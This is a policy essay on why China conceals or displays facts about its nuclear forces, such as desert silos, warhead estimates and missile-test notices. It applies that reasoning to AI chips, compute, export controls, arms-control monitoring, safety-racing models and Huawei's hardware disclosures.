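China's displays of its weapons have become grander. At the September 2025 parade, it showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time (Cheng, 2025, *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*). One vehicle carried a canister marked DF-31BJ. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, thinks the J stands for *jing* ("well"), the PLA's word for a missile silo. If so, China paraded a silo-based missile even though it had barely acknowledged building the silos.

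China's missile tests have changed too. After two launches into the Pacific in 1980, China fired its long-range test missiles towards its own western territory, often without notice (Liang, 2026). In September 2024, it warned several governments before firing one into the Pacific again. Australian officials wrote that the warning came the evening before and lacked details, and New Zealand diplomats said the Pacific island states received no warning (Taipei Times, 2025).

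China launched a second missile into the Pacific in July 2026, this time from a submarine. It gave the United States and Japan only hours of notice and Australia about 23 hours (Rodgers, Lin and Li, *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, 2026). A defence ministry spokesman still cited the warning as proof of the armed forces' openness (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026). China can clearly give longer notice, because its 2009 agreement with Russia requires 24 hours.

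### What outsiders had to find

In 2021, researchers outside government found three fields of missile silos in China's northern deserts. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, all begun since March 2020, and another 30 in mountains elsewhere. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills while the government said nothing. Officials later denied any significant expansion and said China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons".

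The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though it may have happened when no commercial satellite was taking pictures. The Pentagon also revealed that China had launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession into western China in December 2024. China had announced the single launch into the Pacific three months earlier, but the salvo received very little public reporting.

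China has become more secretive about its plutonium. It has not reported its stock of separated plutonium, which can be used in warheads, to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) dates the decision on the size of the new force to 2015–16. A government about to enlarge its arsenal has an obvious reason to stop publishing such figures, though the timing may be a coincidence.

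China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was its first full statement on the subject since the discovery of the silos. In it, the government accuses the United States of creating "severe threats" to stability and lists areas in which China is improving its forces, including early warning, rapid response and survivability. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, found no acknowledgement of the build-up in the white paper.

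### How many warheads?

China has never published the total number of its nuclear warheads, so every figure is an outside estimate. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the arsenal at about 600 warheads, and a year later they raised this to about 620. Kristensen and colleagues collected the Pentagon figures below from its annual reports.

| Year of estimate | Warheads | Estimate by | Source |
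|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (looking back) | about 290 | Hui Zhang | Zhang |
| 2020 | low 200s | Pentagon | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2022 | over 400 | Pentagon | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2023 | over 500 | Pentagon | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2024 | over 600 | Pentagon | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2025 | about 600 | Federation of American Scientists | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2026 | about 620 | Federation of American Scientists | Kristensen and colleagues |

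The apparent fall between 2019 and 2020 comes from comparing figures from two different estimators. There is also less independent confirmation than the table suggests. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, but Hans Kristensen works for both SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists. He and his colleagues can match the Pentagon's total of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, whose contents they can't see.

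American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too many. But in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that China had outpaced every American estimate (Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

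Although the estimates are uncertain, China is much stronger than when Kardon wrote. It had about a twentieth as many warheads as the United States then and has about a sixth now, if the Federation's estimate of 3,700 American warheads is right. In 2019 most of China's warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China now has about 475 launchers for missiles that can, though many may be empty. Over the same years it staged bigger displays, as Kardon predicted. It also gave some notice of tests and published a more believable budget, but Kardon's prediction has largely failed for data, because China disclosed nothing new about the number or location of its nuclear weapons.

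### Four explanations

Chinese diplomats would say there is nothing to explain, because China is still the weaker side. At a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2025, the American delegation said the United States had published its warhead numbers twice in four years. The Chinese delegate replied that China "doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues*, 2025). In April 2026, the ministry repeated that China's force was "nowhere near" the American or Russian one (*Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

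Zhang's history makes the fear behind these statements believable. China built its force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and it could do almost nothing against the United States. When the United States became the main adversary, Chinese leaders worried that accurate American weapons would destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences would stop the rest. By this reasoning, China should disclose more once it is confident that it can hit back. According to Rust's *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), Wu Riqiang argued in 2025 that this point may be near, at least for measures to reduce nuclear risks.

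But China is not the weaker side everywhere. It spends more on defence than the next 22 Indo-Pacific countries combined, so by its own argument it should be fairly open with its neighbours. China could answer that anything it tells Fiji will reach Washington. That is a fair reason not to discuss its missile silos with Fiji, but it hardly justifies not warning Pacific islanders about a missile test in 2024, since China had already warned Washington.

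A harsher view is that weakness was always a pretext for secrecy. The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*, from an Australian defence think-tank, accuses Beijing of deliberate obfuscation. It looks suspicious that official texts now rely on "national conditions", a justification China can keep using as it grows stronger. On the other hand, China had good reason to hide its long-range missiles when it had only 20. It also had an excuse available when the silos came to light, but at first it said nothing. Zhao points out that if American weapons were the main reason for the build-up, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Records of Chinese leaders' private discussions could settle whether the argument was sincere, but outsiders do not have them.

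The silence is easier to explain if the party-state is secretive by habit, whatever the balance of power. Zhao describes nuclear policymaking under Xi Jinping as increasingly closed. Shortly before the silos were discovered, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible, and many say in private that they don't understand the military case for the build-up. Withholding information from China's own strategists prevents some leaks, but it goes well beyond hiding missiles from an enemy. Nor could the windmill story hide the silos, because their coordinates were already public.

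China's secrecy evidently depends on political relations as well as habit, because it does not treat all countries alike. China agreed to 24 hours' notice with Russia, but the Pentagon reports that it has no interest in a similar arrangement with the United States. Chinese officials have told Americans that the two countries should stabilise political relations before turning to nuclear issues.

The remaining explanation is that China shows weapons that deter enemies but hides information that would help enemies target them. This fits more of the record than the other explanations do. An enemy can learn from a parade or a missile test in the South Pacific what China could do to it, but not where the other missiles are.

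Even when everybody knows where the silos are, China can still maintain first-strike uncertainty by hiding which ones hold missiles. Suppose an attacker wants to fire two warheads at every silo that might be loaded. If it doesn't know which of the 320 silos are loaded, it needs 640 warheads. If it learns that only a particular 100 are loaded, it needs 200. The attacker would therefore need another 440 warheads if China kept this information secret, and without them it would have to leave some silos untargeted.

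Secrecy can also hide poor quality, as it did in the 1970s. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen that spring, probably for repairs. If China had described the silos candidly before then, Washington would have learned that some of them might not work.

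Deterrence does not easily explain every case either. Three hundred silos should frighten an enemy, yet China denied them. A salvo of intercontinental missiles is more impressive than a single launch, yet China publicised only a single launch. Perhaps it expected American satellites to see the salvo anyway and preferred not to alarm other countries. This is speculation, and habit is a simpler explanation for the claim that the silos were windmills. Most likely, China decides what to disclose mainly by what deters and what an enemy could target, and ingrained secrecy explains much of the rest. Its sense of weakness is probably sincere, but it explains the secrecy about missiles better than the secrecy about related matters.

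Launch notices offer an easy way to test this. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' warning of missile tests. Giving that warning would expose no hidden weapon, so continued refusal would point towards habit or bad relations with Washington. A harder test will come if China reaches 1,000 warheads. A government that had kept quiet only out of weakness should then be more willing to publish a total. One that was hiding targets might also publish a total, but it would still not say which silos are loaded. If China disclosed neither and gave a new reason for its secrecy, the pretext explanation would look much stronger.

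### What the explanations predict for AI

If China keeps quiet because it is weaker, it should become more open about its models as they catch up, while saying little about its compute. If weakness is a pretext, catching up should make no difference, and officials will find other reasons to withhold whatever they want.

If secrecy is a party-state habit, disclosure depends on who controls the information. Private companies might publish a great deal until the party or the military took a closer interest in their work. They would then publish less, even if China were ahead.

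If China shows what impresses and hides what a rival could exploit, it should advertise strong results, and perhaps some carefully chosen hardware, but conceal anything that would help Washington cut off its supplies. While China trails, this behaviour is hard to distinguish from secrecy caused by weakness. If China took the lead, a government that had been secretive only because it was weak would disclose more, but one that hides whatever a rival could use would have more worth hiding, as the United States did when it built the F-117.

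## Which parts of the argument carry over from missiles to AI?

Chinese writers had missiles in mind when they argued that transparency favours the stronger power. Chips and models are different kinds of asset, and the fear of being struck carries over to them poorly. A state can still fear that a rival will exploit a known weakness, but this fear applies to whichever side depends on the other's supplies, which need not be the weaker side.

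### Striking a known data centre

Data centres are harder to hide than mobile missiles. According to Wu, Chinese launchers move from underground stores to concealed sites when commanders expect an attack. A data centre can't move, and it needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. Satellite images helped Cottier and Bye assess a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. An empty silo makes a cheap decoy, but a convincing decoy data centre would have to use power and give off heat like a working one.

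Satellites show much less of what is inside a data centre, such as which chips it holds, how many of them work and whose computing jobs they run. China's desert silos are similar, because their locations are public but outsiders can't tell which ones hold missiles.

First-strike uncertainty, the main benefit that China's missile force got from secrecy, also has no real counterpart in data centres. A country with 20 missiles may deter an attack if a single one is likely to get through, so the attacker has to find them all. Destroying half of a country's chips halves its compute, which is a serious loss even if the attacker never finds the rest, and the surviving chips can't hit back as a surviving missile can.

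Trained models are even harder to destroy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Its owner can keep copies in a dozen cities. If the weights are open, other people around the world also have copies.

The best-known proposal for deterrence by attacking data centres depends on their being visible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would discourage the bid, but only if each side could see and reach the other's projects. Nuclear deterrence relies on exposed cities and protected missiles. In this proposal, data centres correspond to the cities,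 whose locations are not secret.

The side with less compute might not lose more from such attacks. The site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, while China as a whole has received about 14% as much as the United States. On these rough figures, Colossus 2 is about twice as large a share of American compute as the Chinese site is of China's. If each side destroyed the other's site, the United States would lose more compute, even as a share of its total. But China would probably find it harder to replace the chips, because export controls limit what it can buy.

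Covert sabotage is more likely than bombing, because bombing could start a war between nuclear powers. A saboteur needs to know more than where a building is. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what inspectors could learn while checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed size: how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A government has more reason to keep these facts secret than to hide the building's location.

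### Shortages and suppliers

Washington can use some information about China's AI industry to slow it with export controls, without attacking anything. Officials have to decide which goods to restrict and which companies to blacklist. If China announced that it had plenty of processors but too little of the fast memory that goes with them, officials would know to restrict memory. If it named the trading firm that supplies its chips, they would know which firm to blacklist. Even an announcement that a Chinese factory now makes the missing part could help them, because it would draw attention to the machines inside that factory.

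A state that secretly buys equipment abroad for a nuclear programme is a closer parallel to AI than China's missile force is. Foreign governments can intercept those purchases once they identify the seller. China builds its missiles at home, so Washington could not have stopped production just by learning which component was scarce.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, show how an American strategist might use knowledge of a Chinese shortage. They want the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools, chip designs, advanced packaging and skilled people. They cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. The article is advocacy, and a closing note attributes most of the relevant section to an AI model, so these estimates deserve little weight.

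Some of the cases they collect are more useful. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents from Chinese entities and found at least 11 entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The buyers had published their requirements to attract suppliers, but journalists and American officials could also see from them where the controls were failing. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A supply route like that works only while the manufacturer doesn't know the real destination.

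Secrecy helps the side that depends on the other for supplies, even if that side is stronger overall. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. An American company that relies on those metals has good reason to hide how small its stockpile is, even though the United States is ahead in AI. China is mostly the dependent side in chips, so the argument does support Chinese secrecy there.

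Chinese writers' complaint that equal rules have unequal effects is also strongest here. If both governments had to publish the suppliers of their AI chips, the American list would mostly name companies that China can't stop from selling to Americans, while the Chinese list would help officials enforce export controls. Requiring both sides to publish test scores would not have this unequal effect.

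### Why states exaggerate and why they hide

A rival can also use information in bargaining. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why governments fight even though settling would save both sides money. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100. War would cost each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could avoid the war by sharing information about their real strength.

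States may not reveal their true strength because each wants a good bargain. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because revealing it would expose the state to attack. Fearon shows that an announcement then has no effect if the state loses nothing by making it. The state will announce whatever brings the smallest demand from its rival, regardless of its real strength, so the rival learns nothing.

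Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese government could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. So Japan, which most Europeans thought was the weaker side, was hiding strength. Its secrecy protected the plan but also helped cause a war that most historians think Japan would have avoided if Russia had compromised.

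The weaker-side argument assumes that a weak state's most important secrets are its shortages, but the Japanese case shows that they can equally be its strengths. Rivals may then misjudge the state, which can be dangerous in AI too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and argues that hidden information adds to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

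### When silence reveals weakness

Other states have little reason to believe the announcements Fearon describes, because nobody can check them. If a state can prove what it says, others may also learn something from its silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

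Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't falsify it. This holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a rival thinks a state's compute is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20% of the rival's, and the state wants the rival's average estimate to be as high as possible. If everyone stays silent, that estimate is about 11.7%, so a state with 20% gains by proving it. The rival then knows that a silent state has 5 or 10%, an average of 7.5%, so a state with 10% also gains by proving it. Only a state with 5% has no reason to prove its level, so the rival can infer that a silent state has 5%.

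Providing proof usually has drawbacks for a government. It might have to open its data centres to foreigners, who could use what they saw to tighten export controls. The table shows these drawbacks in the same units as the payoff.

| Cost of proof | States that disclose | What the rival believes about a silent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% and 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 20% only | 5 or 10%, average 7.5% |
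| 13 | none | 5, 10 or 20%, average 11.7% |

If disclosing takes away 6, the 20% state is left with 14, which is still better than the 11.7 it would get by staying silent. The 10% state would be left with only 4, so it stays silent. If disclosing takes away 13, even the 20% state would be left with only 7, so it stays silent too. For losses between about 8.3 and 12.5, the result depends on what the rival expects. If the rival expects a 20% state to disclose, silence looks bad and the state will disclose. Otherwise, silence does little harm and the state will stay silent.

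The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia found a similar result for company managers in 1983. According to Zhu's slides summarising it, managers publish news above a threshold and withhold anything worse, and the threshold falls as disclosure becomes cheaper.

Silence therefore protects a weak state only if disclosure would have serious drawbacks for stronger states too. It did for missiles, because the most convincing proof of a large hidden force would have shown an enemy where to find it. The drawbacks are much smaller for AI models. A company can prove that its model is good by letting outsiders test it, so if it refuses, they may suspect that the model is poor. Proving how much compute a whole country has involves much greater drawbacks.

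The order of disclosure reverses if a state expects to be punished for looking strong. Suppose its rival tightens export controls in proportion to the compute it thinks the state has. The 5% state gains most from proving its level, followed by the 10% state, so the rival can infer that a silent state has 20%. Some foreign analysts may have thought China had thousands of hidden warheads because they assumed it would be more anxious to hide a large arsenal than a small one, whereas Grossman's buyers would have inferred from its silence that it had few.

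Weakness is harder to prove than strength, however. A state can show that it has a lot of compute by revealing a few very large data centres, but to show that it has little, it must persuade its rival that it has no data centres beyond those it has disclosed. A weak state that wanted to reveal its weakness might therefore fail to convince anyone.

Beijing can't be sure which version of the example applies. An American official who believes that China has 20% as much compute as the United States might decide that export controls have failed and should end, or that they are too loose and should be tightened. Beijing may also not know its own total, since companies that use smuggled chips have reason not to report them. If Washington knows this, it will learn less from China's silence, because the Chinese government can't prove a figure it doesn't have.

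### What a rival can do about it

Green and Long (2017) suggest in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret military capability should consider how unusual it is and how easily an opponent could counter it. The government should hide a capability that nothing else can replace and that the opponent could easily defeat. It can more safely reveal one that many others have, or that the opponent would be slow to counter. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability they could duplicate when they doubt the rival's ability to respond.

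In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow about it, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published radio messages it had intercepted from Soviet air defences. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and replacing the codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet military.

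A secret route for buying chips is like the submarine tracking, because a rival that learns of it can soon shut it down. A high score on a mathematics test is more like the radio intercepts, since several laboratories can achieve one and a foreign government can't quickly do much about it.

The United States was stronger at sea than the Soviet Union but still kept its tracking secret, as it did the F-117 stealth aircraft. Whether a rival can counter a capability may therefore predict secrecy better than whether its owner is weak.

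A state can also reveal part of a secret by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*. His example is China's modern destroyers, which look like the best American ones and impress other countries, although outsiders can't tell whether they would perform as well in battle. An AI company can do the same by publishing a model's scores and keeping its training methods secret. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, foreign governments learned what the model could do but not which flaws to repair.

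The Mythos announcement also gives some support to the Chinese complaint that strong states use openness to intimidate. Outsiders know much less about the models inside American laboratories than about American warheads, so an announcement about a model can change their view of American power far more than one about warheads.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

An arms agreement complicates the choice between revealing and hiding, because each side wants proof that the other is complying. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), monitoring under any such deal must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

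They set this out in a model in which one state might secretly build arms and another monitors it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the benefit of the deal that the cheater stands to lose, and *G* the cheater's gain if it succeeds. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, cheating is unattractive if

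[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, either through monitoring or because the new weapons become obvious. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost of trying. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, the chance of detection through monitoring has to be at least 22%. If *G* rises to 60, it has to be at least 44%. So the more decisive a lead in AI would be, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be.

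There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a deal can allow, because the more the monitoring side learns, the better it would do by breaking the deal and turning to war, an arms race or sanctions. If this limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman treat sanctions as one way to exploit what monitoring reveals, so their model already covers export controls.

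They find the problem in cases as different as Iraq in the 1990s and Britain between the world wars. Iraq obstructed inspections, they argue, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Britain, although a great power, resisted inspections that would have revealed weaknesses in its forces. The main agreement that worked in the interwar years limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage without inspections.

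Outsiders cannot see what a data centre computes, even though it is big, expensive and slow to build, like a large warship. The same chips can also serve a shopping site and a military laboratory on the same day. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how easily monitors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply the technology is embedded in both. Military and civilian uses of chips are hard to tell apart, so monitors need to inspect them closely, and because chips are used so widely, close inspection exposes a great deal else. China's concern about what inspection exposes therefore carries over to AI almost intact, even though the fear of a strike does not.

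Daley adds that better technology may not solve the problem. If inspectors use AI to analyse the records they collect, they can detect more cheating, but they can also infer more about experiments and bottlenecks that the agreement doesn't cover. The inspected side has to consider what a rival could work out from the same records ten years later.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

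The weaker-side argument concerns harm to the state that discloses, but information about a rival could also affect everyone by changing how carefully competitors develop AI. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the three situations they compared, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes disaster more likely.

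With full information, a close race is dangerous because the leader must cut safety to stay ahead. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0, which guarantees a disaster, to 1, which rules it out. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in capability, and let *e* measure how bad it is for a team if its rival wins safely, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team in second place can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. This is worth doing only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 gives 80%.

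Information about a rival's AI capabilities can reduce danger by revealing a wide gap, which lets the leader slow down, or increase it by revealing a close race, which pushes the leader to take more risks. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found this in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which compares races where capabilities are unknown, private or public.

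For China, this means different disclosures could have opposite effects. American companies could hurry if China proved that its models are only a few months behind, but they could decide they have time to be careful if it proved that it has a tenth of American compute. The second disclosure could also benefit China if Beijing fears an AI disaster, although it would help Washington aim its export controls.

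Some newer models give more support to transparency. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously decide how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time before releasing them. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which studies a similar contest, competition pushes technology to a dangerous level even under full transparency, and delays in information push it further.

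These results differ from the 2013 one partly because the firms can react to each other. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team can only use information to learn where it stands. When the contest continues over time, a firm can slow down on condition that its rival does too, but it needs up-to-date information to know whether the rival has done so. If the newer models are right, secrecy about unreleased AI systems is more harmful than the 2013 model suggests. All of these models are simplified, and governments may respond differently from the firms in the newer ones.

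The reaction of the side that is behind also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the effect described in its title. If governments behave the same way, a disclosure that calms the leader could make the follower more reckless by showing it how far behind it is.

### Four conditions for secrecy

Whether secrecy helps a state depends less on its overall strength than on whether a rival can exploit the hidden fact, whether the rival already knows it, whether the state can replace what it would lose through disclosure, and whether the state gains by looking strong or weak.

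| Fact | Can a rival exploit it? | Does the rival know it? | Can the owner replace the loss? | Which impression helps the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a hidden missile | Yes, in a first strike | Perhaps | Not in time | Strong |
| Address of a large data centre | Mainly in a war | Usually | Slowly, if it can get chips | Strong or weak |
| Name of a secret chip supplier | Yes, in peacetime | Often not | Only by finding another route | Weak, if strength brings tighter controls |
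| A country's total compute | To some extent | Within a factor of about three | No direct loss | Strong or weak |
| Test score of a released model | Hardly | Yes | No direct loss | Usually strong |

A state gains most from secrecy when its rival doesn't yet know a fact and could exploit it, and when the resulting loss would be hard to replace. A secret chip supplier usually meets all three conditions. If the rival already knows the fact or can't exploit it, only the fourth condition matters, and the state can decide whether to disclose the fact based on the impression it wants to make.

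That impression can differ between audiences. Liang Wenfeng stressed China's shortage of compute to investors, but he would have reason to play it down to customers who wanted a reliable service, and to worry about how American export officials might read either statement. A missile force has fewer such audiences, since nobody is deciding whether to invest in it or buy from it.

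## What would China hide or show about its chips and computing power?

Chinese companies talk openly about the speed of their AI chips and the size of the machines they can build from them. They say much less about where the parts come from, how many chips fail in the factory and whose data centres they rent abroad. The table gives a rough judgement of nine facts about China's compute. "Washington" here means the officials who write and enforce export controls.

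| Fact | Who could exploit it | What outsiders know | What Chinese actors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | Washington, in judging whether controls work | The total within a factor of about three | Publish totals, without the chips behind them |
| Chip quality | Washington, in setting performance limits | A great deal | Advertise it |
| Factory output and yields | Washington, in choosing which machines to restrict | Output roughly, yields poorly | Give some output figures, keep yields quiet |
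| Memory supply | Washington, and sellers who could charge more | Roughly | Advertise products, keep makers quiet |
| Stockpiles | Washington, in timing new controls | Roughly | Keep quiet |
| Foreign chips obtained despite controls | Investigators and suppliers | Individual cases | Keep quiet |
| Hardware rented abroad | Washington and host governments | The practice, but few of the contracts | Admit it in private |
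| Cluster locations | Saboteurs, or an enemy in wartime | Most large sites | Make little effort to hide them |
| Electricity supply | Saboteurs, and analysts estimating compute | Fairly well | Make little effort to hide it |

### What Huawei advertises

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, kept its chip plans secret for years. In September 2025 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, described the company's product plans until 2028 in a conference speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He gave release dates and target speeds for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970 chips. He also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine of 160 cabinets in which up to 8,192 chips work as one computer. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes a strategic shift from secrecy to detailed disclosure.

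Huawei publicly displayed the Atlas 950 in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping opened the conference and that the display placed Chinese hardware at its centre. A Huawei engineer explained the design to Graylin or a colleague, giving them more information than a spectator gets about a missile at a parade. But Huawei had scheduled the full system for the last quarter of the year, so customers could not yet test it at full size.

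The boasts also reveal a weakness in Huawei's chips. Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as a system that Nvidia planned for 2026, but only 6.7 times as much computing power. These figures imply that each Huawei processor would have about 12% of the computing power of each Nvidia one.

Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues privately that Huawei's chips were "less than H100", meaning weaker than an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The remark gave away very little, because Huawei's own specifications already showed this. Epoch AI used those specifications to estimate that the Ascend 950 has about half the raw speed of an H100. A chip's speed is hard to keep secret anyway, since the company has to state it to sell the chip and buyers can measure it.

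The performance of the whole machine is harder to judge. Huawei does not publish the machine's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. The bandwidth it publishes measures how fast each chip can send data into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links, where it may queue. Without the bisection bandwidth, Epoch AI could not tell how close 8,192 weak chips come to the performance their combined speed suggests.

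In May 2026 Huawei also announced a chipmaking breakthrough that it said would narrow the gap with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) thought it unclear whether Huawei's unusual method, which stacks layers of circuitry, could produce cutting-edge chips. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip made this way only in 2030. The early announcement may impress customers and foreign governments, but it also gives Washington four years to look for the machines that the method needs.

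### Factory output, yields and memory

Xu's chip plan named no factory and gave no production volumes or yields (the share of chips that work). Defects fall on silicon roughly at random, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one than a small die. If there are *D* defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of *A* square centimetres, the share of dies without a defect is roughly e^(−*DA*).

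Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two main dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. The defect rates below are illustrative, because Huawei's true rate is not public.

| Defects per square centimetre | Working dies at 665 mm² | Working dies at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 20% |

Making dies smaller raises the yield, or the share that work, modestly in a factory with few defects and almost triples it in one with many. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The smaller dies suggest that defects were a problem. But a rival who knew exactly how much silicon SMIC processed would still be uncertain about the number of working chips by a factor of more than three.

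If American officials knew that a poor yield came mostly from one production step, they could restrict the machines or spare parts for that step. A general admission that China is behind is much less useful to them. Xu said openly that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time", but American officials already knew this, since their own restrictions were partly responsible.

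Huawei does publish some numbers about output. Xu said in 2025 that it had installed more than 300 of its earlier SuperPoDs, each with up to 384 chips. A year later the figure was more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand full SuperPoDs would hold 384,000 chips, less than half of the 800,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025 alone. The announcement only sets a minimum for Huawei's total output.

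Most estimates of total output come from analysts and the press. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which matches the company's expectations as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Chan cites a report that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver another 500,000.

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Xu announced two kinds of HBM that he described as Huawei's own. Goh and Pan (2025), in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*, treated the announcement as one of the main points of the speech, since foreign companies had supplied Huawei's memory until then.

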